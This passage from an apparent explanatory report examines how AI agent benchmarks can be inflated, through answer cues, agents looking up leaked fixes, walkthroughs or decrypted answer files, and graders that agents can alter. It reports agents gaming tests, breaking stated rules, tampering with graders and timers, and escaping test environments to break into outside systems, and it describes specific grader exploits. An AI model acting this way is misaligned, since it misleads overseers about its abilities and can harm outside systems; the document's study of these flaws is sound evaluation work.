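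Yang and colleagues found that 63 of 199 benchmark issues, or 31.7%, contained the exact name of a file to be fixed. They had matched each benchmark issue with one from the same software project that was outside the benchmark and had a fix of similar date and size. Of these control issues, 57 of 199, or 28.6%, also named a file to be fixed. The six-issue difference could easily be chance, so the 31.7% is weak evidence of a flaw in how the benchmark was built.

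The control group therefore suggests that people who report software problems often name the file, and that the file names in the benchmark come from this habit. If a score is supposed to show how well an agent handles ordinary bug reports, the file names belong in the test. If it is supposed to show that a model can find the right file by reasoning, or remembers it from training, the file names are a problem because they let a model answer without doing either. This is true even though they appear at a similar rate in the control group. Both rates are minimums, because the search found only exact names and missed descriptions that identify a file just as clearly.

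To remove the cue, Yang and colleagues dropped every pair in which either issue named a file, which eliminated 98 of the 199 pairs. The remaining benchmark issues averaged 172 words, compared with 328 for the dropped ones. A score on these shorter issues might not hold for the ones that were dropped.

### Reading high and low scores

A high partial-input score shows that a system could do well without the skill, but not that a system given the full question ignores the part that was withheld. Gururangan and colleagues gathered some evidence on the second point by splitting SNLI into examples their partial-input classifier got right and examples it got wrong. The best full-input system they tested scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second, and they concluded that such systems rely heavily on the cues. But the second group may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cues.

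A better test is to change the part that the baseline left out. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took 300 SNLI examples that simple models had got right, mostly ones likely to contain cues, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a girl is riding her ox in a desert. Moving her from a green field to the Sahara in the premise changes the hypothesis from false to true. A system that used only the hypothesis would get all of the rewritten examples wrong, because it would keep giving the old label.

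The full system got about 73% right, even though it had trained on data full of cues. It got only 42% right on changes from "might be true" to "true". So it used the premise most of the time. These results cover one model from 2022, and other systems may rely on the cues more.

Image tests have the same problem. If a model gives the same answer with and without a photograph, it may have ignored the photograph, or it may have used it and reached the answer it would have guessed anyway. *Mirage Probes* (2026) therefore treats the comparison as only a proxy for what the model does when the image is present.

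A low partial-input score also doesn't rule out shortcuts that use the full input. Feng and colleagues showed this by adding one code word to each premise and one to each hypothesis in SNLI. The two words together identified the label, but either word alone was equally compatible with all three labels. A model that saw both sentences could therefore get a perfect score without understanding either, and testing it on one sentence alone would not reveal the shortcut.

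A milder version of this appears in the real dataset. A model that saw only the hypothesis got 70.1% right. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%, so the extra word let it solve 15% of the examples that had seemed to need the whole premise. For instance, it learned that a boy is probably not crying if the premise's last noun is "camera", apparently because children in captions that mention a camera tend to be smiling at it.

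A baseline could miss the variable-order shortcut in the causal-discovery test for the same reason. A system given only the order might score poorly because it would have no information about which variables are linked. With only shuffled data, it would identify many of the links but often not their direction. The shortcut requires both the order and the data, and a researcher would have to suspect the order before thinking to test for it.

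## When can the answer be looked up during the test?

An agent with a web browser or a command line can pass a test without any cue in the question if it can find the answer elsewhere, as the agent that copied the OpenLibrary fix did. Evaluators create this problem when they build tests from bugs that have already been fixed or puzzles that have already been solved, because the agent can often still access the solution.

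### Later versions of the code

An evaluator sets up a task in SWE-bench Verified by restoring a software project to the date of the bug report. Programmers usually keep a project's history in git, which stores each saved change as a commit. If the evaluator restores the files but leaves the whole history in the folder, the agent can still read the commit that fixed the bug.

*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) includes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked up the answer. It had to fix a bug in Django, a toolkit for building websites. The model searched the git history, found a commit describing the fix, checked that the project did not yet contain it, and wrote the same change. It also reproduced the explanatory comments, which is good evidence of copying, because two programmers who fix a bug in the same way rarely explain it in the same words.

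Viewing later commits does not always reveal the answer. CAISI found runs in which Claude Opus 4 viewed commits from after the report, but none in which it viewed the official fix. In two other runs, OpenAI's o3 solved the task after downloading and reading a newer version of the code, which it could have done even if the git history had been deleted.

The best-known case is IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model whose developers claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* that the model got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by listing the git history and copying the fixes. The developers had used outdated copies of the test environment that left future commits readable. When they repeated the test in the official environment, the model scored 76.2%. The explanation about outdated copies comes from a blog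 review, aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, so it is less certain than the two scores.

The score fell by much less than the amount of copying would suggest. A quarter of the correct answers is about 100 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, but a fall of 5.2 points is only 26 tasks. If both figures are right, and the model did about as well as before on the other tasks, it could solve roughly three-quarters of the copied tasks without copying.

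The research group Epoch AI closes both routes in its own version of the test. Its *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the group deletes all git history from after the original report and blocks network access. The group also preinstalls the software each task needs, so the agent doesn't need to download anything.

### Walkthroughs, answer files and later news

Cybench is a set of 40 "capture the flag" challenges from hacking competitions. The competitor has to break into a vulnerable program, or analyse some files, to find a secret string called the flag. After a competition, organisers and competitors often publish walkthroughs, some of which include the flag. In one of CAISI's runs, GPT-5 downloaded walkthroughs from the web and searched them for "HTB", which appears in that competition's flags. It then submitted the string it found.

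The answer may also be in the test's own files. CAISI discovered that agents had found a Cybench flag accidentally included in a configuration file. Wang and colleagues list "answers shipped with the test" among eight recurring flaws in agent benchmarks, a category that includes answers an agent can download from a public address.

Forecasting tests have a similar problem if they use past events. Suppose an evaluator does not want to wait months for results, so she asks whether a central bank raised interest rates in June and tells the system to answer as if it were still May. A system that can search the web may find the answer in a July article, even if the article is about something else and only mentions "the second rise in a row" in passing. She can restrict the search to pages dated before June, but those pages may contain later edits or sidebars with newer headlines. She can avoid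 the leak by asking only about future events, but then she has to wait for the results.

### An experiment with three prompts

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents look for answers on Cybench and whether telling them not to makes a difference. They gave 23 medium-difficulty tasks to 22 models from seven companies. Each agent worked on an isolated virtual computer, or sandbox, with a command line and tools for searching and reading the web. The program it had to attack ran in a separate sandbox. A run ended after 30 minutes or 1,000 steps.

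Every model tried every task once under each of three prompts, for a total of 1,518 runs:

- The baseline prompt gave no instruction about cheating.
- The standard prompt told the agent to solve the challenge legitimately. It ruled out searching online for the flag or solution and reading the flag from the task's own files.
- The severe prompt listed the prohibited actions in more detail, warned that the evaluation was monitored, and threatened automatic failure even if the flag was correct.

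Grok 4.20 mostly stopped without doing anything under the standard prompt, so Kouremetis and colleagues excluded those 23 runs and analysed the other 1,495.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcript (the full record) of each run to look for shortcuts. It tended to miss signs of them in long transcripts, so a second program searched for patterns such as a competition's name in a search query. The model then reconsidered the cases where the two disagreed, and a person settled any that remained.

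Two kinds of behavior counted as shortcuts. One was searching the web for a walkthrough, solution or flag. The other was "infrastructure probing", in which the agent looks for the flag or the solution files in its own sandbox. Making the vulnerable program reveal its flag did not count, since that is the point of the exercise.

The *pass rate* is the share of tasks with a correct flag, however the agent got it. The *solve rate* excludes passes that show any sign of a shortcut.

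| | Baseline | Standard | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs analysed | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Runs with a shortcut attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Passes | 210 | 204 | 185 |
| Passes with signs of a shortcut | 78 (37.1%) | 30 (14.7%) | 11 (5.9%) |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |

Models often tried to solve the problem before looking up the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent more than 200 messages trying to get past a filter on a web server, then searched for a walkthrough and learned that an extra slash in the address would work. On another task, Claude Opus 4.8 gave up after about 37 messages. It remarked that the challenge was a known one, downloaded the organisers' collection of solutions, and found the flag written out in one of the files.

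Runs with a web shortcut fell from 161 under the baseline prompt to 25 under the severe one, while runs with probing rose from 15 to 20. Seven models probed under the severe prompt but not under the baseline, so the warning may have moved some of them from searching to probing. But probing rose far less than searching fell, so the main effect was to stop shortcuts.

The prompts' effect also varied widely between models. Opus 4.8 tried a shortcut on 65.2% of tasks under the baseline prompt and on none under the severe prompt, while Qwen3 Coder Next tried one on 17.4% of tasks under all three prompts. Even under the severe prompt, eight models passed at least one task with a shortcut. DeepSeek-R1 was the only model that never tried a shortcut, but it passed only 2 of its 69 runs, so it is weak evidence that a capable model would also avoid them.

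### Was it cheating?

Kouremetis and colleagues call all of these shortcuts cheating, which is a strange word for many of the baseline runs because they had given the agents a web search tool and no rule against using it to find a solution. A security professional who looked up a published solution at work would be doing her job well. Finding a walkthrough may also take some skill, but not the skill Cybench is supposed to measure.

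They also counted a search as cheating based on its wording, whether or not it returned anything. The 33.0% is therefore the share of runs in which an agent tried to look up or locate the answer, even if it failed. Some of the 78 passes may not have depended on the search, since an agent could search for a walkthrough, find nothing useful, and then solve the task itself.

CAISI's definition requires the model to solve the task, so it covers a baseline run in which an agent finds the flag online but not one in which the search fails. AISI's definition depends on the task's scope and rules, so it is debatable whether a baseline search meets it.

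The word fits much better under the other two prompts, which stated the rules. In eight of those runs, the model referred to the rule before breaking it. For example, Qwen 3.6 Plus found a walkthrough under the severe prompt and wrote that it should not read it. After about 80 more messages without success, it opened the walkthrough and used the solution.

### What the shortcuts added to the score

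Under the baseline prompt, the pass rate was 15 points higher than the solve rate, which counts every pass that used a shortcut as a failure. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole gap to cheating and describe some scores as inflated up to fivefold. That overstates the inflation, because some of the models that used a shortcut could have solved the task without it.

Under the baseline prompt, Opus 4.8 passed 19 tasks, but only 8 without signs of a shortcut, which Kouremetis and colleagues count as inflation by a factor of 2.4. Under the standard prompt it passed 20, all without such signs, so it had apparently been looking up answers it could have worked out. For GPT-5.4, the model with the fivefold inflation, passes without signs of a shortcut rose from 2 out of 10 to 9 out of 11.

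A better estimate subtracts the solve rate under a stricter prompt from the baseline pass rate. With the severe prompt, the difference is 41.5 − 34.4 = 7.1 points. With the standard prompt and the same 21 models in both conditions, it is 6.4 points. This assumes the prompts did not affect the models' work in other ways. The estimate may still be a little high, because some models kept taking shortcuts on tasks they could have solved.

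The shortcuts made the biggest difference on a few hard tasks. On three encryption tasks, all 20 of the models' passes under the baseline prompt showed signs of a shortcut. In 195 runs of these tasks across all three prompts, the models succeeded only once without a shortcut. A pass on one of these tasks is therefore very weak evidence of skill. On an easier task, a shortcut may have changed only how long the task took.

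Differences between individual models are less reliable because each model tried each task only once per prompt. Even when neither run involved a shortcut, the result on a task changed between prompts 18.9% of the time. Kouremetis and colleagues calculate that a model's total could vary by chance by about four tasks out of 23. Opus 4.8's gain of 12 clean passes is well outside that range, but many of the smaller changes fall within it.

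The solve rate can also be too high. The tasks come from competitions held between 2022 and 2024, so a model's training data may include the walkthroughs. If the model reproduces a memorized solution, the transcript will contain no suspicious search, and the pass will count as clean.

### Why other audits found less

Hamin and Edelman report a far lower figure for the same benchmark. Models succeeded by cheating in 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs. CAISI identified four such solutions, three by GPT-5 and one by o3.

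The figures differ partly because the 37.1% is a share of passes, whereas CAISI's figure is a share of all runs. Dividing the 78 passes by all 506 baseline runs gives 15.4%, still about 50 times CAISI's rate.

The rest probably comes from differences in the rules, the detection and the agents. CAISI counted a run only if the agent used what it found online to solve the task, while Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass that followed a suspicious search. CAISI reviewed old logs with a language-model tool, checked the successful cases by hand, and described its rate as a lower bound. Its agents had to reach the web through general coding tools, whereas the later agents had a dedicated search tool. CAISI also tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on all 40 tasks. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

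Kouremetis and colleagues cite a third audit, Meerkat, that found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs, or 3.4%. The 37.1% is also a share of successful runs, so the denominator cannot explain why Meerkat's figure is so much lower. It may be lower because Meerkat counted only confirmed uses of a walkthrough and cases of overwriting the tests, not searches that merely looked suspicious.

AISI measured attempts on its own hacking tests, which also ask a model to find a flag but set explicit limits on how. It published the results in July 2026, and every model it checked had tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

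| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Each rate comes from 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. AISI detected the cheating with a language-model monitor that may have missed cases, so the rates are lower bounds. Besides looked-up answers, the rates count attacks on systems that were not part of the task, including the ones the models were running on.

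These rates don't measure how much cheating inflates scores. A model can attempt to cheat in one run out of eight without gaining a point, if the attempts fail or the evaluator catches them. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result, and says that to the best of its knowledge no successful cheating has affected its published scores.

One attempt was on a task that was impossible because AISI had set it up incorrectly. The model wrote a program and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if those systems had been less secure.

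### Decrypting the answers to BrowseComp

Epoch AI's solution of blocking the internet cannot work for a test of web research such as BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. The benchmark's makers encrypted the answers they published, but the decryption method and password were in public code.

In early 2026, Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp with one copy of the model directing several others. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes two questions on which the model identified the test it was taking. On one, after hundreds of failed searches and about 30 million tokens (word fragments) of material in twelve languages, it noticed that the question was oddly specific and began to suspect that it came from a benchmark.

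It went through the benchmarks it knew of and ruled out one called GAIA after checking 122 of its questions. It then identified BrowseComp and found the code with the password. Its web tool could not read the encrypted file, so it found another copy on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets, and wrote a program to decrypt all 1,266 answers. It confirmed the answer to its question with an ordinary web search, but on the other question it submitted the decrypted answer without checking.

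The model tried the same thing on 16 more questions and failed, for instance because a site required a login. On four questions, it searched for the benchmark instead of the answer and never gave a usable response. Knowing that a leak might exist can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. Anthropic does not regard the behaviour as an alignment failure, because it had not told the model to avoid such searches.

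Anthropic found 11 questions that the model had answered using benchmark material, including the two for which it had identified the test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the company blocked the leaking sources and reran the 11 questions. The model still got eight right, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. The three it missed may not all have depended on the leak, since a model can get a hard question right on one run and wrong on the next.

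A single copy of the model also took the test, and Anthropic flagged three of its answers. It marked them wrong without running the questions again, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The score in the other run also fell by 0.24 points, after Anthropic reran the questions behind its 11 flagged answers. Marking all 11 wrong instead would have lowered that score by 0.87 points.

The small correction suggests that this score was roughly right, but the test is still unreliable. The downloaded file contained the answer to every question, so a model that looked for the answer at the start of each run could have scored close to 100%.

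### Blocking leaked answers

In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) built a filter meant to keep research agents from looking up answers during a test, and measured how much it changed the scores of existing agents. The filter blocks pages known to host benchmarks, such as dataset pages on Hugging Face and code repositories on GitHub. It also blocks web addresses that contain a benchmark's name, and removes search queries and results that mention it. Restrictions on file access keep the agent away from answer files on the computer it runs on.

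A run without the filter counted as leaked only if its transcript contained a request aimed at a benchmark-related site and a language model then judged that the returned page closely matched the original question. This standard is stricter than the one in the Cybench experiment.

They examined five agents that do well on tests such as BrowseComp:

| Agent | Leaked runs | Accuracy on those tasks, without → with filter | Overall score, without → with filter |
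|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |

The effect on the total depends on how many tasks leak and on how badly the agent does on those tasks without the leak:

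score inflation = share of tasks with a leak × (accuracy on them with the leak − accuracy on them without it)

For Agents-A1, the leak added 0.112 × (91.6 − 46.5), or 5.1 points, to the total score. For Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, the share of questions affected was 0.87% and accuracy fell from 100% to 73%, which gives 0.24 points. A leak makes little difference to the total if it affects few questions or if the system could have answered most of them anyway.

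A five-point difference can still change a ranking. Pang and colleagues' own agent, Glasseeker-9B, scored 61.6% on BrowseComp with the filter on, which is below Agents-A1's original score but above its filtered one. Pang and colleagues stood to benefit from that result, but they have released the filter, so others can repeat the comparison.

The filter would have blocked the Hugging Face copy that Opus 4.6 used, but it could miss an answer quoted on an unlisted site that does not name the benchmark. It also blocks GitHub pages that might contain legitimate evidence, so part of the fall in accuracy could come from losing useful sources.

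Restricting what a model can look up doesn't remove answers it already knows. When Pang and colleagues removed all web and file access, GPT-5.5 still answered up to 28% of BrowseComp questions, compared with an average of 1.5% for a group of smaller open models. Some of those answers may come from memorised test material and some from broad general knowledge. In either case, a model can start from a likely answer and use the web only to check it, which is much easier than the open-ended search BrowseComp is supposed to test.

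## When can a score be had from the scoring software itself?

An agent that can neither solve a task nor look up the answer may still be able to change what the grader reads. SWE-Lancer was an extreme case, because an agent could replace the tests. More often, the agent can't alter the tests but can alter something else the grader relies on.

### What the grader takes on trust

A grader opens files, runs programs and reads the messages they print, and it works only if all of these are what the evaluator intended. A *trust boundary* separates what a program can safely rely on from what an outsider may have changed. In a benchmark, the outsider is the agent under test. An evaluator can find the boundary by listing everything the grader reads and checking whether the agent could have written each item.

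In SWE-bench Verified, the agent submits a patch, a set of changes to a project's files. The benchmark applies the patch inside a container (a closed-off environment with its own files and programs) and runs the project's tests there. The test program reports whether each test passed, and a grader outside the container reads the report. Wang and colleagues point out that the patch can affect this report because it is in the same container as the tests.

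The CAISI runs showed that an agent gains nothing by editing the test files, because the benchmark restores them. But it restores only the files on its list and leaves new ones in place. The test program automatically loads a settings file if the project folder contains one, so a patch can add one that makes the program report every failure as a pass. Wang and colleagues did this in nine lines, and the same patch passed all 500 tasks.

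### A search for flaws in ten benchmarks

Wang and colleagues wanted to find flaws like this before any agent used them. They reviewed known incidents and sorted the causes into eight classes:

| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| The agent and the grader share an environment | SWE-bench Verified runs the patch and the tests in one container |
| The answers come with the test | NetArena, a test of network management, published 5,000 questions with their answers |
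| The grader runs the agent's text as code | AgentBench, a collection of varied agent tasks, does this with some answers to database questions |
| A response can instruct a language-model judge | WebArena, a test of web browsing, pastes the agent's answer into the judge's instructions without marking it off |
| Answer matching is too loose | WebArena accepts some answers that merely contain the right word or number |
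| The scoring logic has gaps | MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning work, does not record a failure when its scoring function crashes |
| The grader trusts output that the agent can alter | FrontierSWE, a set of long programming tasks, takes the score from a file that the agent can write |
| The agent has needless permissions | AgentBench runs its database test with full administrator rights |

They then built BenchJack, a program that directs a coding agent through an audit in three stages. The agent first finds the scoring code, lists the tasks and works out where the tested system's output reaches the grader. Next it searches the code for each of the eight flaws, with help from standard tools that pick out risky commands. Finally it writes an exploit, runs it, examines the tasks where the exploit failed, and revises it until the score stops rising.

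The exploit has to get its score without solving any tasks. It must start the benchmark in the official way and leave the benchmark's files alone until the test begins. After that, it may use only the information and actions available to a model during the test.

BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and produced a working exploit for each benchmark. On nine of them, the exploit passed about 90% or more of the tasks. On AgentBench it passed 33%, because it worked on only one of the five kinds of task. An AI auditor counted the flaws, so that count is less certain than the exploits, which Wang and colleagues ran.

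The number of flaws is also a poor guide to how far a score can be inflated. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark, and one flaw that affects the whole benchmark can raise a score more than dozens that each affect a single task. Shared environments were a main factor in four of the ten exploits, and so was trust in output that the agent could alter.

At least one of the perfect scores overstates what an attacker could achieve. On WebArena, a scripted program stood in for the model, and on some tasks it also answered in place of the grader's language-model judge. A real agent could not have answered for the judge and would have had to persuade it.

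A different review, *Terminal Wrench* (2026), reports a much lower figure: an agent could bypass more than 15% of the graders in one benchmark of command-line tasks. Each task in such a benchmark has its own test suite, and a reviewer who checks the suites may miss a flaw in the software that runs them all.

### What patching could repair

Wang and colleagues then had a second coding agent patch each benchmark, and ran BenchJack again on the patched versions. The patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but BenchJack could write new ones. The table gives the share of tasks it could pass before and after the first round of patches. Of the two benchmarks not yet mentioned, SkillsBench tests coding and Terminal-Bench tests work on the command line.

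| Benchmark | Before patching | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 100% | 6% |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% |
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% |

Only the first four fell by more than half. Wang and colleagues repeated the cycle on these four, and all were below 10% within three rounds. On WebArena and OSWorld, BenchJack could no longer find any exploit. In their summary, they describe the four as falling from nearly 100%, which is true of all except AgentBench.

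An exploit rate of zero means that this attacker found no exploit, but a better one might still succeed. A patch can also lower the rate by making tasks impossible. On some OSWorld tasks, the grader takes the expected answer from the virtual computer the agent has been using. One patch scores these tasks zero, which stops the exploit but would presumably fail an honest agent too.

### Why shared environments resist patching

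Terminal-Bench runs its tests on the same virtual computer that the agent has just used, where the agent has administrator rights. One patch made the grader put secret random markers around the test output so that an agent could not insert fake results from elsewhere. BenchJack's new exploit replaced the program that runs the tests with one that printed fake passes, which then appeared between the genuine markers.

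The patch for FrontierSWE deleted any score file the agent had left. On several tasks, however, the test script stopped with an error before it reached that step, so the benchmark still read the agent's file. On SkillsBench, a clean-up step removed suspicious files below a certain size, so the exploit padded its files with comments to reach that size.

All three repairs ran on a machine that the agent controlled, and an agent with that control can usually alter or bypass a repair. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the data the grader reads came from a different process, user account or container than the agent's. In the patched SWE-bench Pro, for example, the program that interprets the test results runs outside the container, the agent's code cannot write to the grader's folder, and there is no network connection. BenchJack could still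 pass 23% of the tasks, all in Python projects, because the outside program still interpreted text that the submitted code could influence.

Separating the answers from the agent is not always enough. A patch to MLE-bench moved the private answers out of the agent's container, but BenchJack could still pass the same share of tasks because the answers could be worked out from public data.

In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) estimated how well each kind of isolation would prevent exploits on its own. They gathered 178 versions of tasks from three benchmarks, all with flaws that an agent had exploited in at least one run, and worked out which exploits each precaution would have made impossible. Grading in a separate environment did best. It would have blocked the exploit in 82% to 95% of the affected tasks for each of four kinds of flaw: readable hidden files, control over files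 the grader trusts, unsafe handover of the agent's work, and scores from a source the agent can alter.

Simpler measures can provide some of this benefit. Hiding the grader's files until the agent has finished would have stopped most of the exploits that relied on reading them. Cutting off the internet would have removed only about 2% of the exposures, since most of these exploits were local. However, Zheng and colleagues did not rerun the agents, and an agent blocked from using one exploit may look for another.

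No form of isolation helped with graders that give credit when something goes wrong, or with tests whose criteria are too weak. In one run, an agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. The agent submitted a file that switched off Lean's core check and then gave an invalid proof. A separate grader rebuilt the project from scratch and still gave full marks, because the setting that disabled the check was in the submitted file.

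### Full marks for doing nothing

A grader that gives credit when something goes wrong can reward an agent that never attempts an exploit. Terminal-Bench used to pass a task if every test result in the report was a pass, so a task with an empty report also passed because it had no failures. WildClawBench gave full marks to the empty book summary for a similar reason. When Shao and colleagues rescored that run with a check that the submission was valid, the mark fell from 1 to 0.

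OSWorld has a weakness similar to τ-bench's, where a null agent scored 38% on the airline tasks. About 30 OSWorld tasks are impossible, and the right response is to declare failure. An agent could originally pass them by declaring failure at once. After the first patch, it had to take at least three other actions before declaring failure. BenchJack's new exploit waited three times, declared failure, and passed 29 tasks without looking at any of them.

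An agent can also pass by giving every possible answer. Another 2% of τ-bench's airline tasks check only that the reply contains certain text from the database, so an agent that printed the whole database would pass those too, for a total of 40%. After patching, the WebArena exploit similarly used a single reply that listed every number from 0 to 999 along with words such as "yes" and "no".

Zhu and colleagues turned cases like these into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One part covers whether a task requires the target capability, for example whether the evaluator has kept the answers away from the agent and cleared out data from earlier tasks. KernelBench had left correct results in the graphics chip's memory, where submitted code could read them. Another part covers whether the grader recognises success correctly, and the last covers whether the benchmark's makers report its weaknesses.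 Of the ten benchmarks they assessed, seven had flaws in their tasks, seven in their grading, and all ten in their reporting.

Zhu and colleagues also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One of the attacks extracts information from a database by making it pause and timing the response. The grader only searched the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could earn credit by including the command somewhere it never ran. This flaw inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. Another check was supposed to detect whether the agent had made the application contact a forbidden server, but the agent could contact the server itself. The researchers became suspicious because agents kept passing this check in trial runs. Blocking direct access lowered success rates by 10 points.

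A speed test can also be exploited through its warm-up. Programs often run slowly the first time, so evaluators let them warm up before starting the clock. Shao and colleagues constructed a probe in which the warm-up and the timed run used the same inputs. The submitted program stored its results during the warm-up and looked them up during the timed run, which took about 0.009 milliseconds. Storing results is a normal way to speed up a program, so the code did not look suspicious. Fresh inputs for the timed run would remove the shortcut. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, has reported cases in which leading models manipulated the timer in real evaluations.

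### What models do in ordinary runs

An exploit shows that a score is possible without the skill, but not that any published score came about that way. Wang and colleagues did not test whether leading models use these exploits in normal evaluations, and they say some of the exploits might be hard for a model to construct. BenchJack could study all of the scoring code in advance, which an agent often cannot do during a task.

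An agent may also solve a flawed task honestly, as in the table-matching run on AutoLab. Zheng and colleagues found an exploit or an attempt at one in 314 of the 456 runs they studied, or 69%. This share doesn't estimate how often agents try to exploit tasks, because the researchers selected the 456 runs from more than 31,000 and included some in which people had prompted the agent to look for exploits.

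The best evidence on ordinary runs comes from *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026). The researchers ran 14 models eight times on each of 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Language models read all 2,912 runs for signs that an agent was pursuing the score without doing the work, and a person checked each case included in the count. The researchers counted 38 such runs, or 1.3%. Ten of these involved copying worked examples that came with a task, which Cole and colleagues consider the least clear-cut kind.

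No attempt to tamper with the grader raised a score. A model called Inkling tried to hide rule-breaking changes by editing the software that collects an agent's changes, but the grader used its own clean copy of that software. GPT-6.1 Sol tried and failed to reconstruct the hidden test cases by guessing the random seeds behind them. Eight attempts of other kinds earned nonzero scores, which Cole and colleagues set to zero. This lowered no model's average by more than 0.13 points and didn't change the rankings.

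These results come from an unusually well-defended benchmark. The grader runs separately and offline. Before release, Cole and colleagues tested whether each task could resist exploits by telling agents to pursue the score without doing the work, sometimes giving them the grader's source code. The 1.3% rate includes failed attempts, so blocking exploits would not in itself have lowered it, but the defences may have left agents with fewer exploits to try. The rate varied between models and was highest for Gemini 4 Argon, at 5.3%.

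In ordinary runs on other benchmarks, too, faults in the scoring software seem to account for fewer passes than published answers do. Shao and colleagues examined the passing runs on Frontier Science, a set of research problems. Flaws in the grading or the software around it accounted for 1.1% of GPT-5.5's passes and 0.5% of Kimi-k2.6's, while published solutions accounted for 61% and 66%.

Agents take shortcuts much more often when the shortcuts are easy to reach. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted shortcuts in artificial machine-learning tasks, and seven leading agents took them in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered this rate by only 6.2 percentage points, whereas the strictest prompt in the Cybench experiment cut shortcut attempts by about three-quarters. Wang and colleagues cite evaluations by METR in which o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited the scoring in more than 30%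 of runs. Because the shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* were planted, its results don't show how often a typical benchmark contains one.

Training may also affect how often a model uses exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with R1-Zero, a related model given further reinforcement learning, which is training that rewards a model for successful results. DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. *EvalSafetyGap* calls this suggestive because the comparison covers a single family of models.

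Benchmark makers have started to repair their tests. According to *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench revised 28 of its 89 tasks after a review by its users. But revising individual tasks would not by itself move the grading off the agent's machine.

Running the grader separately protects the score only as long as the agent can't reach it. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of repair tasks, reports that in an earlier version of one task, an agent used a flaw in the environment to run its own code on the grading machine. In July 2026, during internal hacking evaluations such as ExploitGym, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face systems. The company describes this as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

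## How much do repeated scores give away?

A system that cannot read or alter its grader still receives a score. If it can submit more than once, it can compare its scores and work out hidden answers from the differences.

### Working out the answers from the score

Suppose a test has *n* yes-or-no questions, and the tester reports the exact share of right answers after each submission. A participant who knows nothing about the subject starts by answering "yes" to everything, then changes her first answer to "no". If the score rises by 1/*n*, "no" is right, and if it falls, "yes" is right. She repeats this for each remaining question and knows every answer after *n* + 1 submissions.

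*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that can inflate a score with far fewer submissions. The attack targets competitions like those on Kaggle, a site where teams compete to make the best predictions. Each team gets the test questions and uploads a list of predicted answers. Kaggle scores one part of the list for a public leaderboard during the competition and uses the rest for the final ranking.

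The attacker submits *k* lists of random guesses and keeps those that get at least half the answers right. For each question, she takes the majority answer among the lists she kept. These lists match the hidden answers very slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up their advantages while many of their errors cancel out.

Blum and Hardt prove that, with probability 2/3, the final list beats 50% by at least a constant times √(*k*/*n*). They don't give the constant, but by a standard approximation the typical gain is about 0.23 × √(*k*/*n*) when *k* is much smaller than *n*. With 4,000 questions, the typical gain would be about 7 percentage points after 400 submissions and about 11 after 1,000.

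None of this gain carries over to other questions. In the simulated competition that Blum and Hardt attacked, 4,000 of the 12,000 answers counted towards the public score, and the attacker did not need to know which ones. Her final answers to the other 8,000 questions were still right only about half the time.

The attack works because the participant chooses her final list after seeing the earlier scores. If she had fixed 1,000 lists in advance, there would be at least a 95% chance that all their scores on 4,000 questions were within 4 points of their true accuracy. That guarantee does not cover a list she builds from the scores.

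### A ceiling on what a message can reveal

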